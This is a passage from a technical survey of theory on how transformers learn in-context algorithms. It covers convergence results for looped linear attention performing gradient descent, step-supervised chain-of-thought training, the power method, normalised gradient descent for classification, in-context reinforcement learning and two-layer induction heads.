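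For finite prompts, the convergence theorem guarantees that gradient flow brings the loss below any level $\xi$ with

$$\xi \ge \frac{16\,Ld \cdot 16^L}{\sqrt n},$$

in a time of order $\xi^{-(L-1)/L}$. Since the value weight in the corner of $P$ stays fixed at 1, training never meets the saddle at zero that complicated the one-layer proof.

### Prompts with 655 million examples

These guarantees require extremely long prompts. The condition on the minimiser amounts to $n \ge 64\,L^2 d^4\, 16^L$, which for $d = 10$ and two loops is about 655 million examples. At that length $c$ equals 4, so the theorem only places $A$ between $-3$ and 5 times the inverse covariance. Bringing $c$ below 1 takes about 43 trillion examples.

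Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, also pointed out that the loss guaranteed for the looped model is worse than the loss of a single gradient step for every choice of $n$, $d$ and $L$, so the theorem cannot show that looping helps. The guaranteed loss is of order $L\,4^L/\sqrt n$ times a power of $d$, while the loss of a single step is of order $d^2/n$. With 655 million examples, the theorem guarantees only that the minimum loss is at most 1, while one layer achieves about 0.0000002.

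Much of the slack comes from how the proof handles random covariances. Expanding the power $2L$ in the loss produces averages of $\hat\Lambda^k$ for all $k$ up to $2L$. Gatmiry and colleagues bound each average by pairing the Gaussian inputs and counting cycles in graphs built from the pairs. Their bound allows a deviation from the identity of $4kd/\sqrt n$, although the true deviation is of order $1/n$ for fixed $d$ and $k$. For $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the average of $\hat\Lambda^2$ is 1.0011 times the identity, and the bound allows up to 1.8 times. The terms of the expansion alternate in sign, but the proof adds their errors as if none cancelled, which contributes the factor $4^L$.

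Huang, Wang and Lee, whose paper is mainly about chain-of-thought training, repaired the result by writing $\hat\Lambda = I + E$. The fluctuation $E$ has size about $\sqrt{d/n}$ and is exponentially unlikely to be much larger. Because $E$ averages to zero, all first-order terms cancel. The gradient therefore stays close to its value for infinitely long prompts, $-2L(I - A)^{2L-1}$, until the distance between $A$ and the identity falls to order $L \log d\,\sqrt{d/n}$.

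Their theorem needs only $n$ of order $dL^2\log^2 d$ and a starting matrix of bounded size. Gradient flow then lowers the loss to order

$$d\left(\frac{L^2 d \log^2 d}{n}\right)^{L}.$$

The theorem statement omits the leading $d$, but the proof includes it. With about $\log d$ loops, the loss falls below any chosen inverse power of $d$, whereas a single layer on prompts of the same length still has a loss of roughly $d$ divided by powers of $\log d$.

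For $d = 1{,}000$ and seven loops, $dL^2\log^2 d$ is about 2.3 million, compared with $8 \times 10^{23}$ examples in the earlier condition. The new theorem's bound includes an unspecified constant factor, so it doesn't guarantee that 2.3 million examples are enough. The theorem still assumes that training changes only $A$, that the inputs are uncorrelated, and that gradient flow follows the population loss. The proof also uses the trace formula, which is not quite the true loss unless $A$ is a multiple of the identity.

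### An argument for prompts of any length

A short argument that neither paper uses avoids the approximations. For symmetric $A$, the trace formula equals the average of

$$\mathrm{tr}\big((I - \hat\Lambda^{1/2} A\, \hat\Lambda^{1/2})^{2L}\big).$$

The matrix inside the power is symmetric and depends linearly on $A$. The trace of an even power of a symmetric matrix is convex, so the formula is convex in $A$.

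In coordinates where $\Lambda = I$, rotating $A$ leaves the formula unchanged because rotation doesn't change the distribution of prompts. By convexity, replacing $A$ with the average of all its rotations cannot raise the formula's value, and that average is a multiple of the identity. The formula never exceeds the true loss and equals it for multiples of the identity. In the original coordinates, the best symmetric preconditioner is therefore exactly $a\,\Lambda^{-1}$ for every $n$, $d$ and $L$, where $a$ minimises a convex function of one variable.

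If $\Lambda = I$ and $A$ starts at a multiple of the identity, such as zero, the same symmetry keeps it a multiple of the identity throughout training. Gradient flow then reaches the best symmetric preconditioner at every prompt length, even when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

Gatmiry and colleagues call the loss landscape highly non-convex, which is true for general matrices. These matrices can also solve the task in unusual ways. For example, with two loops and infinitely long prompts, a preconditioner $A$ with ones on the diagonal and a single nonzero entry above it gives zero loss, because the square of $I - A$ is zero. Their formula does not show this non-convexity for symmetric matrices.

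Because the averages of $\hat\Lambda^k$ have known formulas, the best $a$ and its error can be calculated. For $d = 10$, where always answering zero gives an error of 10, the results are:

| Examples per prompt | Error, one layer | Error, two loops | Best $a$, two loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.55 | 2.11 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.0025 | 0.99 |

Looping already helps with 20 examples, and its advantage grows quickly with the length of the prompt.

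### Training looped linear models

The experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues also succeeded in settings far outside those their theorems cover. With $d = 10$ and uncorrelated inputs, looped models quickly reached a low loss, and more loops lowered it further. One layer looped $L$ times did about as well as $L$ separate layers. The best separate layers should do somewhat better, since they can take unequal steps. Training may have left the separate layers nearly equal, which would explain the similar loss, but the comparison does not test this.

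For $d = 5$, Gatmiry and colleagues varied the prompt length $n$. The loss converged for every $n$ above 1, and they report that $A$ ended very close to the identity even with $n$ below $d$. This is plausible only up to a scale factor. With four examples and two loops, the best factor is about 0.36, and the unscaled identity would give 11 times the error of always answering zero.

In another experiment, training with a single loop did not converge, and the paper gives no reason. One loop should be the easiest case, because the loss is then a convex quadratic function of $A$. The optimiser's settings may be the cause, or training may only have appeared not to converge because $A$ was compared with the identity, when the true minimiser is the smaller matrix $\frac{n}{n+d+1} I$.

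Models trained with only two or five loops kept improving when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for more loops at test time. They leave a proof to future work, but the algebra suggests an explanation. An extra loop shrinks the error on a prompt in every direction if $a$ times the largest eigenvalue of the prompt's covariance is below 2. For $d = 10$, $n = 100$ and the best two-loop value $a = 0.89$, the eigenvalue must be below 2.24, and it is usually around 1.6. Gaussian inputs very rarely exceed this limit, but when they do, the error grows with every loop. The average error over all possible prompts must therefore rise eventually, though the rise may never appear in a finite test set.

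Extra loops also helped on inputs with a different covariance. Gatmiry and colleagues prove a matching guarantee for prompts whose covariance lies between $\zeta\Lambda$ and $(2 - \zeta)\Lambda$ for some $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. If the training prompts were long enough, the squared error shrinks roughly like $(1 - \zeta)^{2L}$. With $\zeta = 0.5$, each loop at least halves the remaining error. Multiplying inputs with covariance $\Lambda$ by 1.5 raises their covariance to $2.25\Lambda$, which is above the upper limit. With $A = \Lambda^{-1}$ and a long prompt, each loop then multiplies the error by $-1.25$, so ten loops make the squared error about 87 times larger.

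### Short prompts with weights set by hand

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, asked whether multi-step gradient descent really needs a number of examples exponential in the number of loops. In their task, the prompt ends with a number $\alpha$ instead of an input, and the model must output a vector whose inner product with the hidden unit vector $w$ is $\alpha$. The looped model solves this by running gradient descent towards $\alpha w$. After $L$ loops its error is at most

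$$|\alpha|\, e^{-L/(2\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the prompt's inputs. For Gaussian inputs, a number of examples proportional to $d$ keeps $\kappa$ bounded. With $\kappa = 4$, for instance, 37 loops are enough to reduce the error to 1%.

This result concerns expressivity, because Chen, Li and colleagues set the weights by hand and choose the step sizes separately. Gradient descent implemented with hand-set weights never needed exponentially long prompts. That requirement came from a theorem about which weights minimise the loss, and only the analysis of Huang, Wang and Lee removes it in that setting.

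### Looping a GPT-2 layer

The theory came after experiments on more realistic models. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaced the 12-layer GPT-2-style model of Garg and colleagues with a single looped layer that had softmax attention and a feedforward network. This reduced the parameters from 9.48 million to 0.79 million. On linear regression with $d = 20$ and 40 examples, the looped model matched the 12-layer model and came close to least squares.

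Two changes to the training procedure mattered. The first was input injection, which adds the original prompt $Z_0$ to the state $H_t$ before every loop:

$$H_{t+1} = M(H_t + Z_0),$$

where $M$ is the shared layer. Without it, errors rose sharply once the model ran for more loops than in training. The linear model of Gatmiry and colleagues doesn't need this, because its loops change only the labels and leave the inputs in place.

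Yang and colleagues' second change was to the loss, which averaged the error over the last $T$ of $b$ loops, so the model had to reach the right answer and then keep it. They supervised only the model's answer at each of these loops, not the steps of any particular algorithm. For linear regression they chose $b = 20$ and $T = 15$. With smaller $b$, the error could grow again when the model ran for more loops than in training, and with large $T$ the gradients could become unstable. With well-chosen values of $b$ and $T$, the model reached a stable fixed point, where further loops barely changed the answer.

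A single layer had to be looped about 20 times to match a standard 8-layer model, and looping it 12 times was not enough to match a 12-layer model. But the looped model needed fewer distinct training prompts to learn. It also did better on sparse regression, where only three of the 20 entries of $w$ are nonzero. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the standard Transformer.

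The looped model performed better than the standard one on inputs that varied more in some directions than in others, but worse when all inputs were three times larger. Its error also stopped falling at a small positive value, while least squares is exact up to rounding. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model imitates an iterative method on its training distribution but has not learned an algorithm that works for every input distribution. Their results support a weaker form of claim 4, in which ordinary training produces an iterative procedure but not necessarily gradient descent.

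### Layer normalisation and the power method

Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, proved convergence for a different algorithm, the power method, and trained both attention matrices at once. The model must find the direction in which the inputs of a prompt vary most, starting from a random unit vector $v$. The power method does this by repeatedly multiplying $v$ by $XX^\top$ and rescaling the result to length one. The looped model uses linear attention followed by a simple layer normalisation that rescales every token to length one.

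Training starts with the merged key-query matrix at zero and the value matrix at zero except for one identity block. The inputs have unit length, and their distribution looks the same from every direction. Under gradient descent on the population loss, each matrix then keeps a single trainable number. With $\rho$ for the product of the two numbers, the output after $L$ loops is

$$\frac{(I + \rho\, XX^\top)^L v}{\lVert (I + \rho\, XX^\top)^L v \rVert}.$$

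The identity comes from the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. $\rho$ grows without limit, like the square root of the number of training steps, so the identity becomes negligible. The direction of the final output, which is all the loss depends on, therefore approaches that of exactly $L$ steps of the power method.

Wu, Zhang and Cao interpret this as gradient descent preferring the power method over other algorithms. Much of that preference comes from the special starting point and the symmetry of the data, because they leave only $\rho$ free.

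The result depends on normalisation. Without it, a large $\rho$ would make the output far too long, so training settles on a finite value $\gamma$. This happens even if the model trains directly on single steps of the power method. When the layer is looped, each pass multiplies the error in the angle by about $(1 + \gamma\lambda_2)/(1 + \gamma\lambda_1)$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest distinct eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. The power method has a smaller factor, $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$. With eigenvalues 4 and 2 and $\gamma = 2/3$, the factor is 0.64 for the looped layer and 0.5 for the power method. In simulations with $d = 16$ and $n = 32$, the normalised layer's loss approached zero, while the losses of both versions without normalisation levelled off above zero.

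For classification, the evidence is experimental. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* tests looped models with 5, 10 and 20 loops, trained from scratch with $d = 20$ and 60 examples per prompt. The loss compared the final estimate with the true direction of $w$. More loops gave a lower loss and faster convergence, and the 20-loop model's weight matrices developed the structure needed for normalised gradient descent.

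### Shared weights with different computations

In the linear models, frozen weights or symmetry force every loop to perform the same kind of step. A more flexible block can perform different kinds of steps in different loops because its input changes. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) shows this with a task in which each node of a graph points to one other node, and the model must name the node eight links away from a given starting node. During training, a two-layer block ran for either eight or six loops, and the loss covered only the final answer.

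The intermediate predictions differed but reached the same target. The six-loop model could not follow just one link per loop, because it would end two links short. The paper concludes, "Sharing weights does not guarantee the same algorithm." The convergence theorems for linear attention therefore do not automatically apply to looped blocks with feedforward networks.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, apply the language of gradient descent to practical looped language models such as Ouro and Huginn. They treat the hidden state $h$ as a set of weights that changes from loop to loop, and the block's output $F(h)$ as a target. In the simplest case, the local loss is the negative inner product of $h$ and the target, which stays fixed while one takes the derivative. A gradient step of size 1 with full weight decay erases the old state and writes in the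 new one:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \big(h_t - F(h_t)\big) = F(h_t).$$

Every loop fits this description, whatever the block computes. Dherin and colleagues made the same point about arbitrary sequences of weight changes. So the description alone is not evidence that training has produced a particular algorithm.

It has been useful for designing models, however. A true gradient step requires the matrix that reads the state to match the one that writes the update, but in two existing architectures they did not match. Making them match lowered the training loss and improved average accuracy on commonsense questions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also derived a new design, OperLoop, with an adjustable step size and explicit weight decay. With the same training compute, its average performance across generative tasks was better than that of the looped and ordinary models they compared it with.

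## Supervising each step of the algorithm

When a model trains only on its final answer, the loss depends on the product of all its steps. For $L$ layers of linear attention, this made the loss a polynomial of degree $2L$ in the preconditioners. Step supervision avoids this product by including the correct estimate after every step in the training data, and the model learns to compute each estimate from the correct one before it. This splits an $L$-step problem into $L$ one-step problems. If every step uses the same weights, these are all examples of the same one-step problem.

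Huang, Wang and Lee proved that training converges for linear regression in this setting. Their model appends each estimate to the prompt as a new token, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, so a single layer can carry out many steps of the algorithm.

### Predicting the weight vector

Most of the earlier regression models predicted the label of a query and never had to output $w$. Huang, Wang and Lee drop the query and ask for $w$ itself. The inputs and $w$ are standard Gaussian and the labels have no noise. After $i$ written steps, the prompt is

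$$Z_i = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_n & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_n & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & w_0 & \cdots & w_i \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & 1 & \cdots & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $w_0 = 0$ and the ones mark the columns that contain estimates. One layer of linear attention computes the next estimate from the last column.

Only three parts of the weights matter in the end. A $d \times d$ block $A$ of $Q$ compares the inputs with the current estimate, another entry of $Q$ multiplies the labels by $-1$, and a $d \times d$ block $V$ of $P$ multiplies the inputs. The layer then outputs

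$$w_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(x_j^\top A\, w_i - y_j\big)\, V x_j.$$

If $A$ is the identity, the attention score in the bracket is the error of the current estimate on example $j$. If $V = -\eta I$ as well, the layer takes one gradient descent step of size $\eta$. The older estimates get a score of zero, so they have no influence.

Without written steps, the best single layer takes the same gradient step as when it predicts a query's label, with the same average squared error, which is of order $d^2/n$. When $n$ exceeds $d$ only by logarithmic factors, this error grows with $d$. If the model first writes $k$ estimates and then its answer, it can take $k+1$ gradient steps, which leaves an error of

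$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (I - \eta\hat\Lambda)^{k+1} w \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\Lambda$ is again the covariance of the prompt's own inputs. With a number of steps proportional to $\log d$, this falls to an inverse power of $d$, so the model recovers $w$ almost exactly.

### How the training converges

The teacher is gradient descent with the same step size $\eta$ for every prompt:

$$w_{i+1} = w_i - \eta\hat\Lambda(w_i - w).$$

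During training, the model always reads the teacher's estimates, never its own. The loss adds up the squared errors of all its next-step predictions. For every step but the last, the error is

$$(V\hat\Lambda A + \eta\hat\Lambda)\,w_i - (V + \eta I)\,\hat\Lambda w,$$

which is zero on every prompt when $A = I$ and $V = -\eta I$. For the last step, the target is the true $w$ instead of the teacher's next estimate. However many steps the teacher takes, the loss has only degree four in the weights.

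Different steps constrain different weights. The first step starts from $w_0 = 0$, so $A$ has no effect on it. By the later steps, the teacher's estimate is close to $w$, so the correct output is almost the same as the input. Matching that output requires $A = I$ but does not determine the size of $V$, which the model must learn from the early steps, where the estimate is still changing.

The proof requires training to start with $A$ and $V$ symmetric and with the same eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of $A$ must lie between a constant $\sigma > 0$ and ½, and those of $V$ must be at most $-\sigma$. The label entry stays fixed at $-1$, which removes the freedom to shift a scale factor between $P$ and $Q$, and everything else starts at zero. For $\eta$ between 0.1 and 0.9, a number of steps $k$ of order $\log d$, and $n$ larger than $d$ by enough logarithmic factors, gradient flow on the population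 loss brings the loss below $\varepsilon$ in a time of order

$$\log d + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

for any $\varepsilon$ down to an inverse power of $d$.

The proof has two stages. In the first, each eigenvector direction evolves almost independently of the others, because $\hat\Lambda$ is close to the identity on such long prompts. The eigenvalues of $A$ rise towards 1, while those of $V$ stay negative but shrink in magnitude, then settle near $-\eta$. By the end of this stage, every eigenvalue is within an inverse power of $\log d$ of its target. This is not accurate enough when there are many directions, because the errors add up. With $d = 10{,}000$, a relative error of 0.1 in every direction gives a total squared error of 100.

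The second stage removes the remaining errors. The terms that couple different directions are proportional to these errors, with small coefficients, so they shrink as training proceeds. This gives a form of gradient dominance near the solution, and the loss falls exponentially, faster than the power-law decay of the looped model trained on its final answer.

The theorem does not quite establish claim 3, even for this easier loss, because training starts from weights that already have the right blocks, the right signs and constant size. It also needs long prompts. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, put the required length at order $d\log^5 d$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and a constant of 1, that is about 16 million examples. With that many examples, a single gradient step already has a squared error of about 0.06, compared with 1,000 for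 always answering zero. Writing out steps does help with much shorter prompts, but the theorem does not cover those.

In experiments, Huang, Wang and Lee trained all the weights from random starts with $d = 10$, $n = 20$ and $\eta = 0.4$, using Adam. Everything outside the predicted blocks went to zero, and the blocks became multiples of the identity with the right product. The final error was far below 3.55, the lowest possible without written steps, and it kept falling as $k$ rose from 10 to 40. A random-matrix estimate puts the error after eleven exact teacher steps at roughly 0.5. Most of that remaining error comes from directions where the prompt's covariance is near 0.1, because each step of size 0.4 removes only 4% of the error there.

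### When the model reads its own outputs

After training, no teacher corrects the intermediate estimates. A small mistake in one step becomes part of the input to the next, so a low training loss alone does not guarantee a good final answer.

Suppose each step adds a new error of size $e$ and multiplies the existing error by a factor $\rho$. If $\rho$ is below 1, the total error is at most $e/(1-\rho)$, which is $2.5e$ for $\rho = 0.6$. After 20 steps, the total can be $20e$ for $\rho = 1$ and about $57e$ for $\rho = 1.1$. Gradient descent with a suitable step size has $\rho < 1$, because it moves every estimate towards $w$ regardless of where the estimate came from. Huang, Wang and Lee show that the trained layer also has this property, so its total error stays bounded as the number of steps grows.

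The layer's formula also shows which errors persist. If $V$ and $\hat\Lambda$ are invertible, the estimate stops changing when $A w_i = w$. An error in $V$ therefore changes how fast the estimate converges but not its final value, as long as the iteration still converges. But if $A$ is 1% too large, the final estimate is about 1% too small, no matter how many steps the model writes.

The same contraction argument covers test inputs with a different covariance, provided its eigenvalues lie between $\delta/\eta$ and $(2-\delta)/\eta$ for some constant $\delta > 0$. With $\eta = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this range is 0.5 to 4.5. The argument also allows the model to write more steps than the teacher did. If the eigenvalues fall outside the range, the error can grow with every step, as in a looped model.

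All this assumes unlimited training prompts. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, study the same task with $M$ training prompts and $K$ teacher steps for each. They train only $A$, which makes the loss convex, and analyse its minimiser for large $n$, $d$ and $M$. The model recovers gradient descent exactly if

$$M(K-1) > \max\left(d,\; \frac{d^2}{n}\right).$$

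Counting equations explains this condition. The teacher's first step contains no information about $A$, so each prompt has $K-1$ useful steps. Each useful step gives at most $n$ equations for the $d^2$ entries of $A$, and the estimates in these steps must also span all $d$ dimensions. For $d = 96$ and $K = 2$, training requires more than 96 prompts if each has 192 examples, but at least 154 if each has 60. Longer teacher sequences proportionally reduce the number of prompts needed.

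Too little training data can cause two kinds of failure. On long prompts, $A$ is correct in the directions that the teacher's estimates covered and zero in the others. Where $A$ is zero, the layer adds about $\eta w$ at every step, even after the estimate reaches the right value. With $\eta = 0.15$, the estimate passes that value after about seven steps and is three times that value after 20, so the squared error grows quadratically. On short prompts, a partly learned $A$ can amplify existing errors, which then grow exponentially. Adding teacher steps can make long runs worse before it makes them stable. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same patterns in experiments with fully trained linear attention and with multi-head softmax attention.

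### One learned update, applied repeatedly

Other algorithms also repeat a single update, so a layer can learn the update from a teacher and then run in a loop. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, by Zhang and Cao, does this for classification. Wu, Zhang and Cao do it for the power method, and Liang and Lai do it for reinforcement learning in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*. Their convergence theorems differ most in where training has to start:

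| Task | Teacher | Starting weights | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $k$ gradient steps | right blocks and signs, constant size | exponential, after a time of order $\log d$ |
| Logistic regression | one plain gradient step | all zero | exponential |
| Leading principal component | one step of the power method | zero, except an identity block in the value matrix | error $\varepsilon$ after order $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ training steps |
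| Reinforcement learning | one SARSA or actor-critic update | near the optimal weights | exponential, but only locally |

As mentioned earlier, the logistic regression layer learns normalised gradient descent instead of its teacher's rule. To see why, take the exponential loss that Zhang and Cao use,

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-y_i w^\top x_i},$$

with labels $\pm 1$. If softmax attention has scores $-y_i w^\top x_i$ and values $y_i x_i$, its output is

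$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\, y_i x_i}{\sum_i e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}} = -\frac{\nabla E(w)}{E(w)}.$$

The numerator is the direction of a plain gradient step, and softmax always divides it by the denominator.

Training can start from zero because softmax attention with zero scores still averages the examples, which gives the value matrix a nonzero gradient. In linear attention, all-zero weights would be a saddle point, with zero gradient. By symmetry, training changes only two numbers, a multiplier on the scores and one on the values. The first converges to about 1 and the second to about $\eta e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\eta$ is the teacher's step size and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs. The factor $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ compensates for the typical size of the softmax denominator at the random unit vectors where the teacher's steps begin. The theorem requires the number of examples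 $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$ and the training step size to be very small, so its bound on the number of training steps grows at least like $d^3$. In experiments with $d = 20$ and only 60 examples, training with a much larger step size reached nearly the predicted values.

The layer's difference from the teacher speeds up convergence when the layer runs in a loop. As the classifier improves, the loss $E(w)$ shrinks, and so do plain gradient steps. At a loss of 0.01, the normalised step is 100 times as long as the plain one for the same step size. After $L$ normalised steps, the classifier's direction is within order $\log(n)/(\eta L)$ of the maximum-margin solution, which separates the classes with the widest gap. For plain gradient descent, the corresponding rate is only $\log\log L/\log L$. In tests with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform inputs, the looped layer's estimates closely followed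 normalised gradient descent and beat plain gradient descent.

For the power method, a normalised layer trained with a step teacher learns the same kind of update as the looped model. It multiplies by $I + \rho XX^\top$, and $\rho$ grows during training, so the learned algorithm converges faster as training continues. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 4 and 2, it converges nearly as fast as the power method once $\rho = 10$. The learned algorithm works for any matrix whose columns have length one, including matrices unlike those in training.

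In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. SARSA estimates the long-run value of each state and action as $w^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features. After observing $n$ transitions, it replaces $w$ by

$$w + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big(r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w^\top\phi_{i+1} - w^\top\phi_i\big)\,\phi_i,$$

where $r_{i+1}$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The bracket compares two successive estimates of value. As in linear regression, a linear attention layer can compute the bracket as its attention score and the features as its values. The agent then chooses actions by the new estimates, which improves its policy, its rule for choosing actions. Actor-critic methods also store the policy's own parameters and update them directly.

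Liang and Lai prove that gradient flow converges exponentially to weights that perform the teacher's update, provided that it starts inside a narrow tube around the set of optimal weights and the training environments are varied enough. Their experiments used 5,000 random environments with nine states and four actions, and started with small random values in the relevant blocks and zeros in the others. The learned blocks matched the predicted ones with a cosine similarity of 1.000, a much stronger result than the theorem guarantees. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) studies the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. It shows that weights performing one evaluation update per written step are among the global minimisers of its training loss, which is weaker than showing that training converges to them.

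### Imitation or discovery

One objection to these results, as with parity, is that the designer supplies the algorithm. If a model learns gradient descent from examples of gradient descent, that shows it can imitate the algorithm, but not that it would learn it from training on answers alone.

The trained model can copy its teacher's shortcomings. On long prompts with uncorrelated inputs, a single gradient step of size close to 1 nearly solves linear regression, but a model whose teacher uses $\eta = 0.4$ learns 0.4 and leaves 60% of the error after each step. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the trained models fell short of the best policy by the same margin as their teachers. The result also depends on what the designer puts in the prompt. The actor-critic prompt includes a precomputed direction for changing the policy, and when Liang and Lai replaced it with the raw features,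 the model no longer recovered the exact update.

The logistic regression theorem weakens the objection only a little. The student ends up with a better algorithm than its teacher's, but the improvement comes from the division built into softmax.

The power method provides stronger evidence, because Wu, Zhang and Cao prove that their looped model learns it from the final answer alone. The model's excess loss falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ training steps, not much slower than the $t^{-2/3}$ rate with a teacher. Step supervision is therefore unnecessary for this algorithm, at least with the theorem's special start and symmetric data.

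Cai and Cao ask whether a model can move beyond its teacher. They first train on gradient descent steps, as Huang, Wang and Lee do. Then they remove the teacher, let the model read its own estimates, and compare every written estimate with the true $w$. They prove that the model comes to approximate the Heavy-Ball method,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla R(w_t) + \beta_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

which adds part of the previous move to each gradient step. No Heavy-Ball steps appear in the training data.

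Heavy-Ball's gain over gradient descent depends on how much the prompt's covariance varies between directions. With ten examples per dimension, the covariance's eigenvalues range from about 0.47 to 1.73. In the long run, each step of gradient descent with the best fixed step size leaves 57% of the error, while each Heavy-Ball step leaves 32%. A model with separate layers also reaches 32% with the best unequal step sizes. A single shared layer can match this with Heavy-Ball because the earlier estimates remain in the prompt, where attention can use them.

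The proof describes the written estimates through polynomials in the prompt's covariance. Training would lead to Heavy-Ball because this method, with the right coefficients, gives the best polynomial of every degree. The second training stage thus goes beyond imitation by selecting the best method, but only from a small family that the architecture and the starting weights define.

The theorem is also far from practical sizes. The number of written steps grows like $(\log d)^{1/4}$, so doubling the number of steps requires raising $d$ to the 16th power. For a relative error of 0.1, $d$ must be at least about 1.6 trillion if the unspecified constant is 1. Training also starts from a special pattern and keeps one block of weights at zero.

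The most direct experimental answer to the objection comes from Zhang and Cao's looped classifiers, which were trained only on the direction of the true classifier, never on gradient steps. The 20-loop model still learned the same weight structure as the step-taught layer, with a multiple of the identity in the value matrix and a negative multiple in the key-query matrix. The loss did not specify these blocks, and other matrices in their place would have given a different update. The looped design helped because it makes every step use the same rule and reserves a place in the prompt for the current estimate. Zhang and Cao show the learned weights only for the deepest model, and their convergence proof does not cover this kind of training.

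## Two-layer circuits learned in stages: induction heads

An induction head is a circuit of two attention layers that continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. If B followed A earlier, the circuit predicts B after the next A. Take the prompt C A B D A. The first layer copies into each position the token just before it, and the second layer compares these copies with the current token, A:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
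|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | D | A |
| Copied by the first layer | none | C | A | B | D |
| Copy matches the current token | no | no | yes | no | no |

The second layer attends to position 3 and outputs the token there, B. If several positions match, it averages their tokens. In A B A C A B A, B follows A twice and C follows A once, so the circuit gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current token, and this average estimates them from the prompt.

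*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because B and the second A share no information at first. One layer is enough in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025), because each token's embedding already includes the previous token.

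In regression, sharing weights across layers helped because every layer could repeat the same update. In an induction circuit, one layer selects tokens by position and the other by content, so a looped block would still have to learn both kinds of selection.

### How the first layer finds the right position

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that training can find both layers. Their prompts have $T$ tokens drawn from $K$ symbols. A hidden graph, the same for all prompts, gives each position at most one earlier position as its parent. The parent's token sets the probabilities for the child's token through a matrix $\pi$, which changes from prompt to prompt. For example, each position's parent in a Markov chain is the one before it, while in prompts that alternate inputs and labels, each label's parent is its input. The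 last token is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it.

The simplified model keeps only two trainable matrices. $F$ scores pairs of positions in the first layer, and $G$ scores pairs of symbols in the second. With $f_{ij}$ for the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ in the first layer, the second layer gives position $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{j \le i} f_{ij}\, G_{s_T s_j}\Big),$$

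where $s_j$ is the token at position $j$. The prediction is the weighted average of the tokens. Training starts with $F = 0$ and $G = \beta_0 I$ for a small $\beta_0$. Gradient descent on the population loss first changes only $F$, then only $G$.

During the first stage, the gradient on row $i$ of $F$ depends on the numbers

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s, s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, \Pr(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\Big] - 1,$$

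where $\mu$ gives the long-run frequency of each symbol. If $j$ is the parent of $i$, then $g_{ij}$ equals the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how far they are from independent. Other positions are related to token $i$ only through its parent, and information can only get lost along the way. The parent therefore has the largest $g_{ij}$, and its score grows fastest.

Two symbols are enough for an example. Suppose each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 in half of the prompts and 0.1 in the other half. For a position $k$ steps back, the formula gives the average of $\lambda^{k+1}$, where $\lambda$ is 0.8 or −0.8:

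| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_{ij}$ | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.26 |

The signal is strongest at the correct position, but the positions three and five steps back also receive one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) saw the same alternating pattern in trained Transformers, whose first layer temporarily favoured looking back an odd number of tokens.

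By the end of the first stage, every position with a parent puts all but a share of order $1/T$ of its attention on that parent. In the second stage, $G$ grows until matching tokens dominate the average. For Markov chains, the final loss is within order $\log T / T^{c\gamma}$ of the lowest possible, where every transition probability is at least $\gamma/K$ and $c$ is an unspecified constant. This rate may be slow. If $c\gamma$ were 0.1, halving the bound would require prompts more than 1,000 times as long.

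The trained model also works for transition matrices unlike those in training, as long as they satisfy the same lower bound. This proves claim 5 for the induction head, at least for models trained in these two stages.

### Matching several earlier tokens

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, let the next token depend on several earlier ones, for example those one and two steps back. The first layer now needs several heads, and the model must work out which earlier tokens to compare. Its parts are:

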